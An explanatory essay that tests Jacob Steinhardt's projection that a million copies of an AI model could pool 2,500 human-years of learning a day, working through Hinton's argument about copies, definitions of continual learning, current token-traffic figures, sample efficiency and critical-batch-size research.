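# Shared learning across AI model copies and the state of continual learning

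## The 2023 projection and the ideas it rests on

In shared learning, a company runs many copies of one AI model at the same time, each dealing with different people and problems, and then uses what all the copies encountered to update every one of them. People can't pool experience this way, because a person has to listen, read or practise to learn from a colleague, and most of what the colleague knows is never passed on.

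In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quantified the idea in his essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which projected the abilities a large language model would have at the end of the decade. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Steinhardt measured how fast these models had been improving and extended the trends, allowing for reasons they might change. He worried that forecasters who assume only slight improvements on today's systems will keep underestimating a fast-moving field.

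The fourth of his five main predictions concerned shared learning. In his example, ChatGPT talks to millions of users and learns something from each conversation. The resulting changes go to a central server, which averages them and applies the average to every copy. A system like that could observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime, since a million copies running for an hour add up to 114 years. Steinhardt estimated that the copies would complete 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day.

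This was Steinhardt's median guess about a future system, and he said it might be wrong. He also thought parallel learning could be one of the most important advantages models have over people, because it would let them pick up missing skills quickly, so the number is worth checking. A system that is poor at tax law on Monday and has centuries of practice by Tuesday would be much harder to plan around than one that improves a little with each release.

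Steinhardt credited the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023. Hinton's version is about what digital computers can do that brains can't.

### How a neural network learns

In WBUR's radio interview *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton gave a good lay account of how the brain learns. A brain cell receives pings from other cells. Each ping injects some electric charge, and the amount depends on the strength of the connection it came through. A cell that receives enough charge becomes active and sends pings of its own. The brain learns by changing the strengths of the connections.

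An artificial neural network simulates this on a computer, with numbers called weights, or parameters, in place of connection strengths. Programmers write a fairly short piece of code that sets the rule for changing the weights, and the values of the weights come from the data. Hinton says there are now trillions of weights.

Training is the process of changing the weights until the model does its job well. For a language model, a training step goes roughly like this. The model gets a passage of text and predicts the next word. The training program compares the prediction with the word that really came next and measures the error. Then it works out, for every single weight, whether raising that weight slightly would have made the error bigger or smaller, and by how much. The full list of these numbers, one for each weight, is the gradient. (The standard procedure for calculating it is backpropagation,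 which Hinton helped to introduce.) Finally the program shifts every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. That shift is an update. In symbols:

θ′ = θ − η·g

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step.

One example makes a poor guide to anything, so developers calculate the gradient over many examples at once and take the average. The group of examples is a batch. Averaging is also what allows many machines to work together. Suppose that 1,000 machines hold the same weights, and each calculates the gradient for its own equal share of the batch. The average of those 1,000 gradients is exactly the gradient that one enormous machine would have calculated from the whole batch:

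g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000

So for that one step, splitting up the work doesn't reduce what the model learns. Suppose there are three copies, and the changes computed for one weight are +0.03 from the first copy's data, +0.01 from the second's, and -0.01 from the third's. The shared update is the average, so the weight rises by 0.01 in all three copies, and they start the next round identical. If the copies had started with different weights, there would be no reason to expect the average to be useful, because each gradient describes the slope at its own starting point.

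Inference is running a trained model to get answers from it, and by itself it doesn't change the model's weights. Only the input text changes from one request to the next, and the model receives that text as tokens (mostly pieces of words). The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and it has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from around the start of 2026, Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels.

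### Hinton's argument about copies

Hinton set out the argument in a lecture at Cambridge in May 2023, a month before Steinhardt's essay. The abstract, in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), starts with how digital computers are designed. Engineers build them so that the same program runs the same way on any of them. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, which people accepted because they wanted to tell the machine exactly what to do.

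A machine that learns what to do could run on cheap, low-power analog hardware and learn to exploit the quirks of its particular device, as brains do. But the learned weights would suit only that device, and the knowledge would be lost when it broke. Hinton calls this mortal computation. The only way to save the knowledge would be to train a newer device to imitate the older one's outputs, which is roughly what happens in a school. He describes this process as slow and painful.

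Digital models avoid this problem because their weights work the same way on every machine. Many copies can look at different data and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a November 2023 talk, Hinton (2023) describes thousands of identical agents doing this with thousands of datasets. He gives this as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports on an October 2023 lecture in which he gave two reasons for having started to warn about AI: the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share information, and the speed of progress in language models.

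The abstract of Hinton's June 2025 lecture, in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, says copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". It gives no derivation, but Hinton has used figures elsewhere that show where such a number could come from. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an excerpt published as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections would exchange roughly a trillion bits each time they averaged their weights. For people, *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives about 100 bits a sentence. By these figures, a single exchange between copies carries as much information as ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds without a break would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

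These figures measure bandwidth, not learning. Most of the trillion bits in an update encode tiny adjustments, many of which are noise or duplicate what a thousand other copies are sending. A sentence reaches a listener who already knows a great deal, so "the bridge is out" can be worth far more than 100 bits to a driver. Hinton is surely right that the gap in bandwidth is enormous. But bandwidth is useful only if the copies have something to share, and this requirement makes the argument harder to apply outside the laboratory.

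But Hinton's thousands of agents are looking at datasets. He is describing training, where the developer has already collected the text and many machines divide up the reading. Steinhardt applied the same mechanism to deployment, where the copies talk to customers and the data is whatever the customers type. A physicist writing for the South Korean news site OhmyNews complains in *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") that Hinton's way of talking encourages people to miss this step. Hinton has compared AI copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. The physicist replies that today's language models don't do this while in service. They learn almost entirely when a developer prepares a new version, and if a chatbot seems to learn from its users, that is because stored text from earlier exchanges goes back into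 its input.

The physicist is right about current systems, and Transformer says much the same. The article's other objections vary in strength. It correctly notes that copies on different hardware don't behave identically down to the last bit, because chips do arithmetic slightly differently, but the stored weights can still be identical and averaging can tolerate a little noise in the calculations. It also objects that one server's data may call for lowering a weight while another's calls for raising it. Averaging will always produce a number, but that number may not be a good one, and this concern would be urgent in deployment, where nobody has chosen the data. The article also points out that turning conversations into new weights and distributing them takes considerable computation and engineering, none of which the model does for itself. These objections don't refute Steinhardt, who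 was writing about what a company could build by 2030, but they do mean that the success of shared learning in training doesn't prove it would work in deployment.

### What counts as continual learning

Arguments about whether AI "learns from experience" often go in circles because people mean different things by it. *Continual learning* is the general term for improving from a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of how well AI agents learn from professional work, gives a definition broad enough to cover nearly everything that goes by the name. Without the paper's subscripts, it reads:

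(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The learner starts with weights θ and retained state s, which is whatever it keeps outside the weights. For a language model, s is mostly text, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past work. The learner then has an experience e, which may include its actions, their results, and any feedback or reward. The procedure U turns θ, s and e into new weights θ′, new retained state s′, or both. The update should improve later performance and preserve useful earlier abilities. Preserving those abilities is hard for neural networks because training on something new can erase much of what a model could do before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

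In the paper, a single e can include many interactions, so Steinhardt's scheme fits its notation. Here, e is the day's conversations from a million copies, U calculates and averages the updates, and every copy receives θ′. The scheme does not use the retained text s.

The formula also helps distinguish in-context learning, written memory, periodic retraining and online learning, which people tend to confuse. Suppose a building-supplies firm in Leeds uses an AI assistant to draft its invoices. The assistant writes 7 October as 10/07, and the clerk tells it that the firm puts the day first and the order number above the address.

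For the rest of that conversation, the assistant gets both things right. This is in-context learning. The correction is in the context window, where it affects every later answer, and neither θ nor s has changed. The learning is fast, since a single remark was enough, but it is lost when the clerk opens a new conversation the next morning, and the assistant puts the month first again. The paper traces this ability in large language models to work from 2020, and Transformer identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.

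Suppose the software around the model (the paper calls it the "harness") saves a note about the firm's invoices and puts it into the context window at the start of each new conversation. This is written memory, in which s becomes s′ and θ stays the same. The next morning's invoice comes out right. Transformer compares a system like this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Like him, the system depends on its notes. If the note is vague, or the harness fails to fetch it, the assistant does no better than it did without the note. Text is easy to copy, so a company could in principle give the note to every copy of the model, but it would have little reason to. Hardly anyone outside the Leeds firm needs to know where the order number goes, and a million firms' notes would never fit in the context window.

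Periodic retraining does change the weights, but the clerk has to wait for it. The developer gathers many records, mixes them with older material, trains a new version and releases it, perhaps months later. Transformer describes this as training the model again on everything it already learned plus the new material, and calls it expensive and slow, though it lists some cheaper workarounds. By then the remark about invoices is one line among millions, if the developer used it at all. The new version may be better at asking how a firm likes its invoices, but it very likely won't have learned what this firm prefers.

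Online learning is the case closest to Steinhardt's example, but the term is ambiguous. *Continual Learning Exam* defines it as a setting in which predictions, feedback and updates alternate as experience arrives. This definition specifies the timing of updates but not whether θ or s changes. By this definition, an assistant that saves a note after every correction is learning online, even though its weights stay the same. Steinhardt meant online learning in the weights. The clerk makes the correction, the system calculates a gradient from it, and within minutes or hours every copy in the world becomes slightly more likely to put the day first.

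That last part is a concern, because at about the same time a clerk in Ohio is correcting another copy in the opposite direction. If the two gradients push on the same weights, averaging them may teach the model nothing, or leave it less certain with both firms. A more useful lesson to share would be something like "check how this customer writes dates", but neither clerk said that. A large enough pool of corrections might still teach the model the general rule, since corrections from British firms would lean one way and those from American firms the other. Models pick up such patterns from unlabelled text in roughly this way during ordinary training, but averaging the corrections doesn't guarantee the same result.

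Around the start of 2026, Transformer reported that the weights of leading models stayed fixed after release, so telling a chatbot it had done a good job did not change them. The article adds that this is partly a good thing, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every piece of feedback. The clerk in Leeds could therefore rely on the context window and on notes, or hope that the next version would do better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that this lack of on-the-job learning is a major bottleneck for AI.

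### The six premises

Steinhardt said that the rate of parallel learning depends on how many copies are running, how quickly they acquire data, and whether the data remains useful when so many copies learn from it in parallel. He gave arguments for all three. His ChatGPT example also assumes that the developer picks the data, that every passage of text comes with its own right answer (the next word), and that nobody is using the model while it changes. These assumptions were easy to overlook in 2023 because ordinary training satisfies them.

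The 2,500-year figure depends only on the first two of the six premises below, which determine how much the copies see in a day. How much they learn from it depends on the other four. If any one of those fails badly, a million copies could go through centuries of conversation and barely improve.

- **Premise 1:** Enough copies run at once, which for Steinhardt's figure means about a million.
- **Premise 2:** Each copy collects new experience at about a human's rate. The important word is "new", since a million copies answering the same question have not had a million experiences.
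- **Premise 3:** The copies' updates combine with little loss, so that a million copies learning for a day get nearly as much out of it as one learner would from the same experiences in sequence.
- **Premise 4:** The combined update adds skill without damaging the rest of the model.
- **Premise 5:** Each interaction yields a signal to learn from. The clerk in Leeds supplied one by complaining. A clerk who quietly fixes the date and sends the invoice supplies nothing, unless the system can see the edit.
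- **Premise 6:** Developers apply the updates quickly to all copies, within something like the day that Steinhardt's figure refers to.

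## How much experience a million copies collect

Steinhardt estimated the figure of a million copies in two ways, one based on the hardware a company would own in 2030 and the other on how many people would be using its model. Both compare the model's speed with a human speed of 380 words a minute, an estimate of how fast people think that is close to how fast they read and listen. OpenAI's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words, so a copy working at human speed processes about 500 tokens a minute.

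### Where the million comes from

After a company trains a model, it can use the same chips to run it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and producing one token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so OpenAI could have produced roughly 9 × 10¹¹ tokens with the amount of computation used for training. At 500 tokens a minute, producing that many would take 3,400 years of continuous work.

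For 2030, Steinhardt expected developers to spend about 33,000 times as much computation on training. He assumed they would follow the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule from 2022 for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. Under that rule the cost of running the model grows only with the square root of the training budget, so the years of work a company could buy for the price of training grow with the square root too, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also four times too big for its budget, which adds another factor of four and brings the total to 2.5 million years. Steinhardt marked this down because developers might run short of good text, and settled on 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. (His stated factors actually multiply out to about 1.4 million, but that is well inside the range.)

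He assumed that the training run would last at most 1.2 years. The same chips could then do 1.8 million years of work in 1.2 years:

1,800,000 / 1.2 = 1,500,000 copies at human speed

The other estimate starts from ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023. Steinhardt guessed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, for a total of about 0.05 million person-days of text every day (which implies about five and a half minutes each). He thought a later chatbot could plausibly see 20 times as much use, with some 250 million people a day, which would bring the total to 1 million person-days. This was a reasonable guess, since Facebook already had 2 billion daily users.

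A million copies running for one day collect a million days of experience, or about 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500. Because copies don't sleep, that day also amounts to 24 million hours of work, or 12,000 working years for a full-time employee who works about 2,000 hours a year. A higher estimate of human thinking speed lowers the total. People think in fragments, and the research Steinhardt used puts their speed at about 4,200 words a minute if you spell out every thought in full sentences. By that measure, the same hardware runs about a tenth as many human-speed copies. The 2,500-year estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten or so, even before accounting for how much the copies learn.

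### How many copies are running now

At 500 tokens a minute, one copy processes 720,000 tokens a day. A million copies process 720 billion a day, or 500 million a minute.

Google processes far more than the roughly 22 trillion tokens a month that a million copies would need. *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* ("Google showed its power"; Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the company as a whole went from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024 to 480 trillion in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026 through its API, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A year earlier the figure was 7 billion, which Google (2025) described as direct use by its customers, so it seems to leave out Google's own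 products. OpenAI's API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute in March 2026, according to *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (Constellation Research).

| Date | Traffic counted | Tokens | Equivalent copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | All Google products (Spider's Web) | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.4 million |
| Spring 2025 | All Google products (Spider's Web) | 480 trillion a month | 22 million |
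| October 2025 | Google API (Google) | 7 billion a minute | 14 million |
| March 2026 | OpenAI API (Constellation Research) | 15 billion a minute | 30 million |
| May 2026 | All Google products (Spider's Web) | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 146 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Google API (Rijo) | 32 billion a minute | 64 million |

The companies' totals are too high to compare directly with Steinhardt's estimate, because Steinhardt estimated the text that copies produce, while the companies count the tokens their models process, which normally includes input as well as output. The published totals don't separate the two. Input can be much larger than output, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often reread the whole history at each one. If an exchange has ten steps and each adds 500 tokens, it contains 5,000 tokens of text, but a model that rereads everything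 at each step processes 27,500.

Still, the missing split between input and output tokens matters less than it might. Google's API traffic amounts to a million copies even if only one token in 64 is output, and Google's total traffic does even if only one in 146 is. Output may be that small a share of tokens for some coding agents, but it almost certainly isn't for ordinary chats and search summaries.

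Google also runs several models, and a copy can only pool updates with other copies of the same model. Suppose, pessimistically, that a tenth of Google's tokens in May 2026 were output and that its busiest model produced a tenth of those. That leaves 1.5 million copies of one model. Nobody outside Google knows the real shares, but they would have to be quite extreme to bring the number much below a million.

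ChatGPT's user numbers support the same conclusion. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Steinhardt's estimate needed 250 million users a day, which ChatGPT reaches if its average weekly user uses it on one and a half days a week. Each user may also now be asking for much more than five minutes of text. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to agents, had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own researchers, who are among the keenest users anywhere, the median person generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

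So premise 1 has come true years early. If every token counts, Google passed a million copies' worth between spring 2024 and spring 2025, probably in the summer of 2024 if its traffic grew at a steady rate. On the stricter count of one model's output, it had very likely reached that level by May 2026.

All of these copies are serving customers, though, and the traffic figures don't include the computation needed for learning. Calculating a gradient means working backwards through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the token did. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, estimates that a lab spends 30–50% of its computation running models for users. Learning from every token would therefore take another 60–100% of the lab's total computation. There isn't much to spare. The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion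 on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that demand for its AI services was well above what it could supply. A company in that position would probably learn from only a fraction of its traffic. Google's volume exceeds that of a million copies by so much that a small fraction would be enough.

### What a human-equivalent year contains

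The human rate in premise 2 is easy to accept because the calculation defines a copy as 500 tokens a minute, but that definition doesn't establish whether the experience is new.

Steinhardt's second estimate counts minutes of text that the model wrote. If a chatbot writes 500 words explaining compound interest, those words come out of weights that already held the explanation. We wouldn't measure how much a lecturer learned this term by how long she talked. She may have learned something from students' questions or exam results, and a copy could likewise learn from users' replies and from how its attempts turn out. But users often write only a line or two. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message has more to learn from, because it finds out something about the world that it couldn't have written itself.

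Even if all the text were new, one day from each of a million people wouldn't be equivalent to 2,500 years of one person's experience. A doctor who follows the same patients for ten years finds out which of her treatments worked. If she saw a million patients only once each, she would become very good at first appointments but would never learn whether her treatments worked. People also notice gaps in what they know, choose to fill them, and connect what they learn to something from years before. A chatbot works on whatever its users bring, and they tend to bring tasks they expect it to do well, so it gets the least practice at the tasks it does worst.

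A million first appointments would include about ten patients with a disease that affects one in 100,000, which many doctors would never see in their careers. Users are also giving AI agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. An agent that works through a task of that size sees some consequences of its earlier decisions, though far fewer than a doctor would see by following a patient for ten years.

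Then there is repetition. On any given day a great many people ask a chatbot how to word a resignation letter, and the thousandth conversation about it adds little to the first hundred. More precisely, it adds accuracy. If a model is estimating how often people prefer the shorter of two drafts, 10,000 conversations pin the answer down to within about half a percentage point, and a million conversations to within about a twentieth of a point. That's 100 times the experience for ten times the precision, on a question nobody needed answered to a twentieth of a point. (The critical batch size, beyond which extra examples in one update bring sharply diminishing returns, is the general form of this effect.)

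But human lives are repetitive too. A person who lived for 2,500 years would spend over 800 of them asleep and many more on routine chores. Repetition greatly reduces Steinhardt's number, but even if 99% of the copies' conversations were worthless duplicates, the remaining 1% would still add up to 27 years of experience a day.

### Lessons that have to come in order

Some learning can't happen all at once, however many learners there are. Ten identical learners could each spend an hour on a different subject, such as bookkeeping, Portuguese verbs or bicycle repair in a simulator. Could we then merge them into one learner that knows all ten subjects as well as if it had studied them one after another?

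A machine-learning engineer will probably expect that ten copies of a model can each study a different subject and then merge what they learn, because training has always divided data among machines. A biologist may doubt it, since no brain does this. But no animal has ever been able to split into ten and merge again, so evolution had no occasion to produce a brain that could use that ability. Its absence in nature is therefore very weak evidence about what a learner built for it could do. Whether the merging works in detail depends on premise 3, but the ten subjects are different enough that at least nothing in the timetable prevents it.

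Suppose all ten learners now study mathematics. The first gets an hour on multiplication, the second an hour on powers, and so on up to the tenth, which gets an hour of graduate-level algebra. The tenth learner understands none of it, because the lesson assumes the previous nine. Merging the ten produces a learner that can multiply but got nothing from several of the other hours. One learner taking the same ten hours in order would learn far more.

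If the developer merges the copies' updates once an hour, a day has 24 rounds of learning, and every copy starts each round with what all of them knew at the end of the last. Running a million copies adds experience to each round but doesn't add rounds. A day of shared learning is therefore closer to a million people taking the same short course in different rooms than to one very long education. Steinhardt's figure makes it sound like the latter because it is the number of copies multiplied by the time each one runs, expressed in years.

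The developer can add depth by merging the copies more often. Each copy can also build on its earlier steps within a task by keeping them in its context window, and the copies can run faster. Steinhardt expected his 2030 model to work at about five times human speed, and estimated that the owner could raise this to 125 times by giving up four-fifths of the total output. The company would then run about 1,600 very fast copies instead of a million human-speed ones, each doing 125 human days of work in a day. The total would drop to about 550 years of experience a day, but each copy would have much more time to build on earlier lessons.

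This works well where the copies can practise by themselves. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, played huge numbers of games in parallel. It also needed many successive rounds, because how much it could learn from each round depended on how well it had learned to play in the previous ones. It could get through the rounds quickly because it played against itself and didn't have to wait for anyone. A copy that learns from customers has to wait for people to act. Even if the assistant thinks at 125 times human speed, a clerk takes just as long to read an invoice, and a customer who needs a week to find out whether a repair held still needs a week.

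Nobody has a good estimate of how much human learning has to be serial. Parallel experience could plausibly shorten a 30-year education to 15 years, but it's much harder to say whether it could shorten it to two. For skills that are mostly wide and shallow, such as knowing the tax rules of fifty countries, the order of lessons hardly matters and Steinhardt's total is a fair guide. I think the total means very little for research mathematics, which is mostly deep, with later lessons depending on earlier ones.

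### How much a model learns from each example

Steinhardt's conversion into human years also assumes that a copy learns as much from an hour of experience as a person does. How much a learner improves per example or unit of experience is called sample efficiency, and language models have a reputation for being very poor at it. Patel gives an extreme estimate in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he writes that during training models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans". If this ratio applied to shared learning, a million copies together would learn as much in a day as one person does.

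Patel doesn't derive the number there, but we can see roughly where one like it could come from. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, uses an estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. This is about 21,000 words a day, or a little over two hours of talk at an ordinary pace, which seems plausible. The amount of computation used to train GPT-3 implies that it was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words.

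GPT-3 therefore read about 2,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, and Llama 3 about 110,000 times as many. The ratio reaches a million only if Llama 3 is compared with a toddler who has heard 10 million words. It falls to about 4,000 if Llama 3 is compared with someone who took in 380 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 20 years, a total of 2.7 billion words. The ratio varies by a factor of several hundred depending on the model and the person, so "a millionth" is at the far end of a wide range.

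The range isn't the only problem with this comparison. Llama 3 was trained on 50 times as much text as GPT-3 and was a much better model, yet by a simple word count it was 50 times less efficient. That is mostly because text was cheap and Meta chose to use more of it. The count measures how much data developers used, which can be far more than a model needed to learn any particular thing. The child and the model also end up knowing different things. A model that can write working code in a dozen programming languages or summarise Danish contract law has learned things from the extra text that a 13-year-old doesn't know. The child has had years of seeing and handling things, which a word count leaves out. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. I'd give that argument only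 moderate weight, since blind children learn to talk perfectly well.

The BabyLM results are a more direct test. Entrants train a model on no more than 100 million words, and the best entries in the first year did about as well on grammar tests as a model trained on trillions. So researchers can close much of the gap in basic language when they try. Grammar is a favourable case, though, because nearly every sentence is an example of it. A fact about Danish contract law might appear in only a handful of documents, and a training set of 100 million words won't include them.

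For shared learning, we need to know how much an already capable model gains from each new experience through a weight update, compared with a competent adult on the job. The ratios above all describe a model that starts from nothing. Steinhardt's copies would start out knowing a great deal, and a learner that already knows a subject can get more out of each new example. The assistant in Leeds needed only one remark about its dates, but that was in-context learning, and Patel is talking about changes to the weights when he calls models inefficient. Nobody has a settled figure for the ratio we need, and it surely differs from one skill to another.

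The table shows how the 2,500-year figure would change with different values, assuming that all of the experience is new. The last column uses Google's API traffic in the third quarter of 2026.

| Efficiency compared with a person | Learning per day, 1 million copies | Learning per day, 64 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,740 years | 175,000 years |
| 1/100 | 27 years | 1,750 years |
| 1/10,000 | 100 days | 18 years |
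| 1/100,000 | 10 days | 21 months |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 day | 64 days |

Even at the bottom row's rate of 64 days' worth of learning per day, a system would get through more than a decade of a person's learning in ten weeks. Volume can make up for very poor efficiency, so Steinhardt's projection is more plausible on this point than Patel's figure suggests.

Pooling experience across copies only helps with tasks that come up often. Millions more people will ask about their tax returns tomorrow, so a company can waste nearly all of that experience and still have enough to learn from. Patel's examples of tasks without that volume are winning court cases, building a business and getting a candidate elected, where the result may take months or years to arrive and nobody can rerun the attempt to find out which decision mattered. The United States holds about 34 regular Senate races every two years,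 so even a million copies following every race closely would have only about 34 results to learn from.

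## Combining what separate copies learn

The easy part of premise 3 is arithmetic. As with the 1,000 machines that shared a batch, averaging the gradients of identical copies gives the gradient of all their data together. If the copies have seen different amounts of data, the server counts each gradient in proportion to the number of examples behind it:

g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + nₖgₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

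The update is the same wherever the gradients are calculated. Each copy could calculate a gradient from its own conversations and send it to a server, as in Steinhardt's example, or a company could collect the conversations and calculate the gradients in one data centre. Shared learning is therefore mathematically the same as central training on the copies' logs.

Sending the logs also takes far less bandwidth than sending gradients. A copy working at human speed processes 720,000 tokens a day, or about 3 megabytes of text. A gradient for a trillion weights, at two bytes a number, takes 2 terabytes, almost 700,000 times as much. Deployed copies that share logs therefore don't need the enormous bandwidth that Hinton describes, although the machines inside a training run do.

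The two routes agree only if every copy calculates its gradient at the same weights and the server averages the gradients before applying the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Most language-model developers use an optimizer called Adam, which scales each weight's gradient by its typical size in recent steps. If each copy ran Adam on its own data first, the average would be different. Central training avoids both problems.

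But premise 3 compares the copies with a single learner that has the same experiences in sequence. When a server averages a million examples into one update, the model can't build on earlier lessons as it learns from later examples. How much learning is lost depends on how much the examples conflict.

### How many examples an update can use

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains when adding examples to an update stops being worthwhile. Suppose the true gradient for some weight, averaged over all possible data, is 1, and the gradients from single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 100. One example is then nearly useless. Noise falls with the square root of the number of examples, so averaging 100 examples reduces it to 10, averaging 10,000 reduces it to 1, the same size as the signal, and averaging a million reduces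 it to 0.1. The last 990,000 examples only refine an estimate whose direction was already roughly right.

The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which noise and signal are equal:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient and |G|² is its squared length. Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of their variances over all the weights. In the one-weight example, the noise scale is 100² / 1² = 10,000.

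To turn this into a speed of learning, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the model's error near its current weights by a quadratic curve. A long step in a noisy direction can overshoot and make the error worse, so a noisier gradient calls for a shorter step. If the developer picks the best step for each batch size B, one update achieves

improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

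A batch equal to the noise scale gets half of the largest possible improvement, and a batch 100 times bigger gets 99% of it. (The simple formula for B_noise assumes that the error curves equally in every direction, which is unrealistic. A fuller version accounts for the curvature but takes more work to measure.)

Over a whole training run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, that a model needs to reach some level of skill:

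S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of updates needed when each one uses an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples needed when batches are very small. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min, and the theory predicts that it will be close to the noise scale. With a critical batch size of 10,000, the trade-off looks like this:

| Examples per update | Updates needed, relative to minimum | Examples needed, relative to minimum |
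|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a skill takes at least 1,000 updates and 10 million examples to learn, and a million copies each supply one useful example a day. A developer who averages each day's examples into a single update needs 1,010 updates, only 1% more than the minimum, but this takes 1,010 days and uses 101 times the minimum number of examples. Splitting each day's examples into 100 batches of 10,000 and training on them one after another takes 2,000 updates, or 20 days. With batches of 1,000, it takes 11 days if the hardware can run 1,000 updates a day.

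Premise 3 fails badly if the developer averages everything once a day, but holds fairly well if the developer collects the day's logs and trains on them in many smaller steps. The second method works for text whose lessons stay the same while the weights change. It works less well in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The logged attempts came from an older version of the model, so they become less useful for training as the model improves.

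All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source. McCandlish and colleagues note that the rule for how noise shrinks holds exactly only under that assumption. Conversations from the same day can be correlated because they share that day's news or, for many American ones in mid-April, a tax deadline. If the gradients of any two examples have a correlation of 0.01, averaging a million gradients reduces the noise no further than averaging 100 independent ones.

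The critical batch size also varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found values from 20, for a network that learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for agents playing the team video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically rose tenfold or more during training, because the model learns the obvious patterns first and the remaining ones can be detected only in a large sample. A large population of copies is therefore most useful for learning hard things, where a single experience provides little information.

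### What later measurements cover

Most research since then concerns pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. They set the threshold at a 20% overhead, stricter than the doubling in the table above. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used the doubling and got the same pattern. They also quote the fit that Zhang and colleagues obtained for a model with 302 million weights, where D is the number of training tokens:

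B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

For 15 trillion training tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, the fit gives about 36 million tokens per update. This extrapolates far beyond the data used for the fit, but a direct measurement on larger models gave a result of the same order of magnitude. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) restarted training from saved versions of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using several batch sizes for each version. After 2 billion tokens, they checked which batch sizes had fallen behind. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens.

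A million copies at human speed process that much in two seconds. A single update on a day of their traffic would use a batch over 40,000 times the critical size. The developer would have to split the traffic into tens of thousands of successive updates to use it well, and would probably run out of hardware first.

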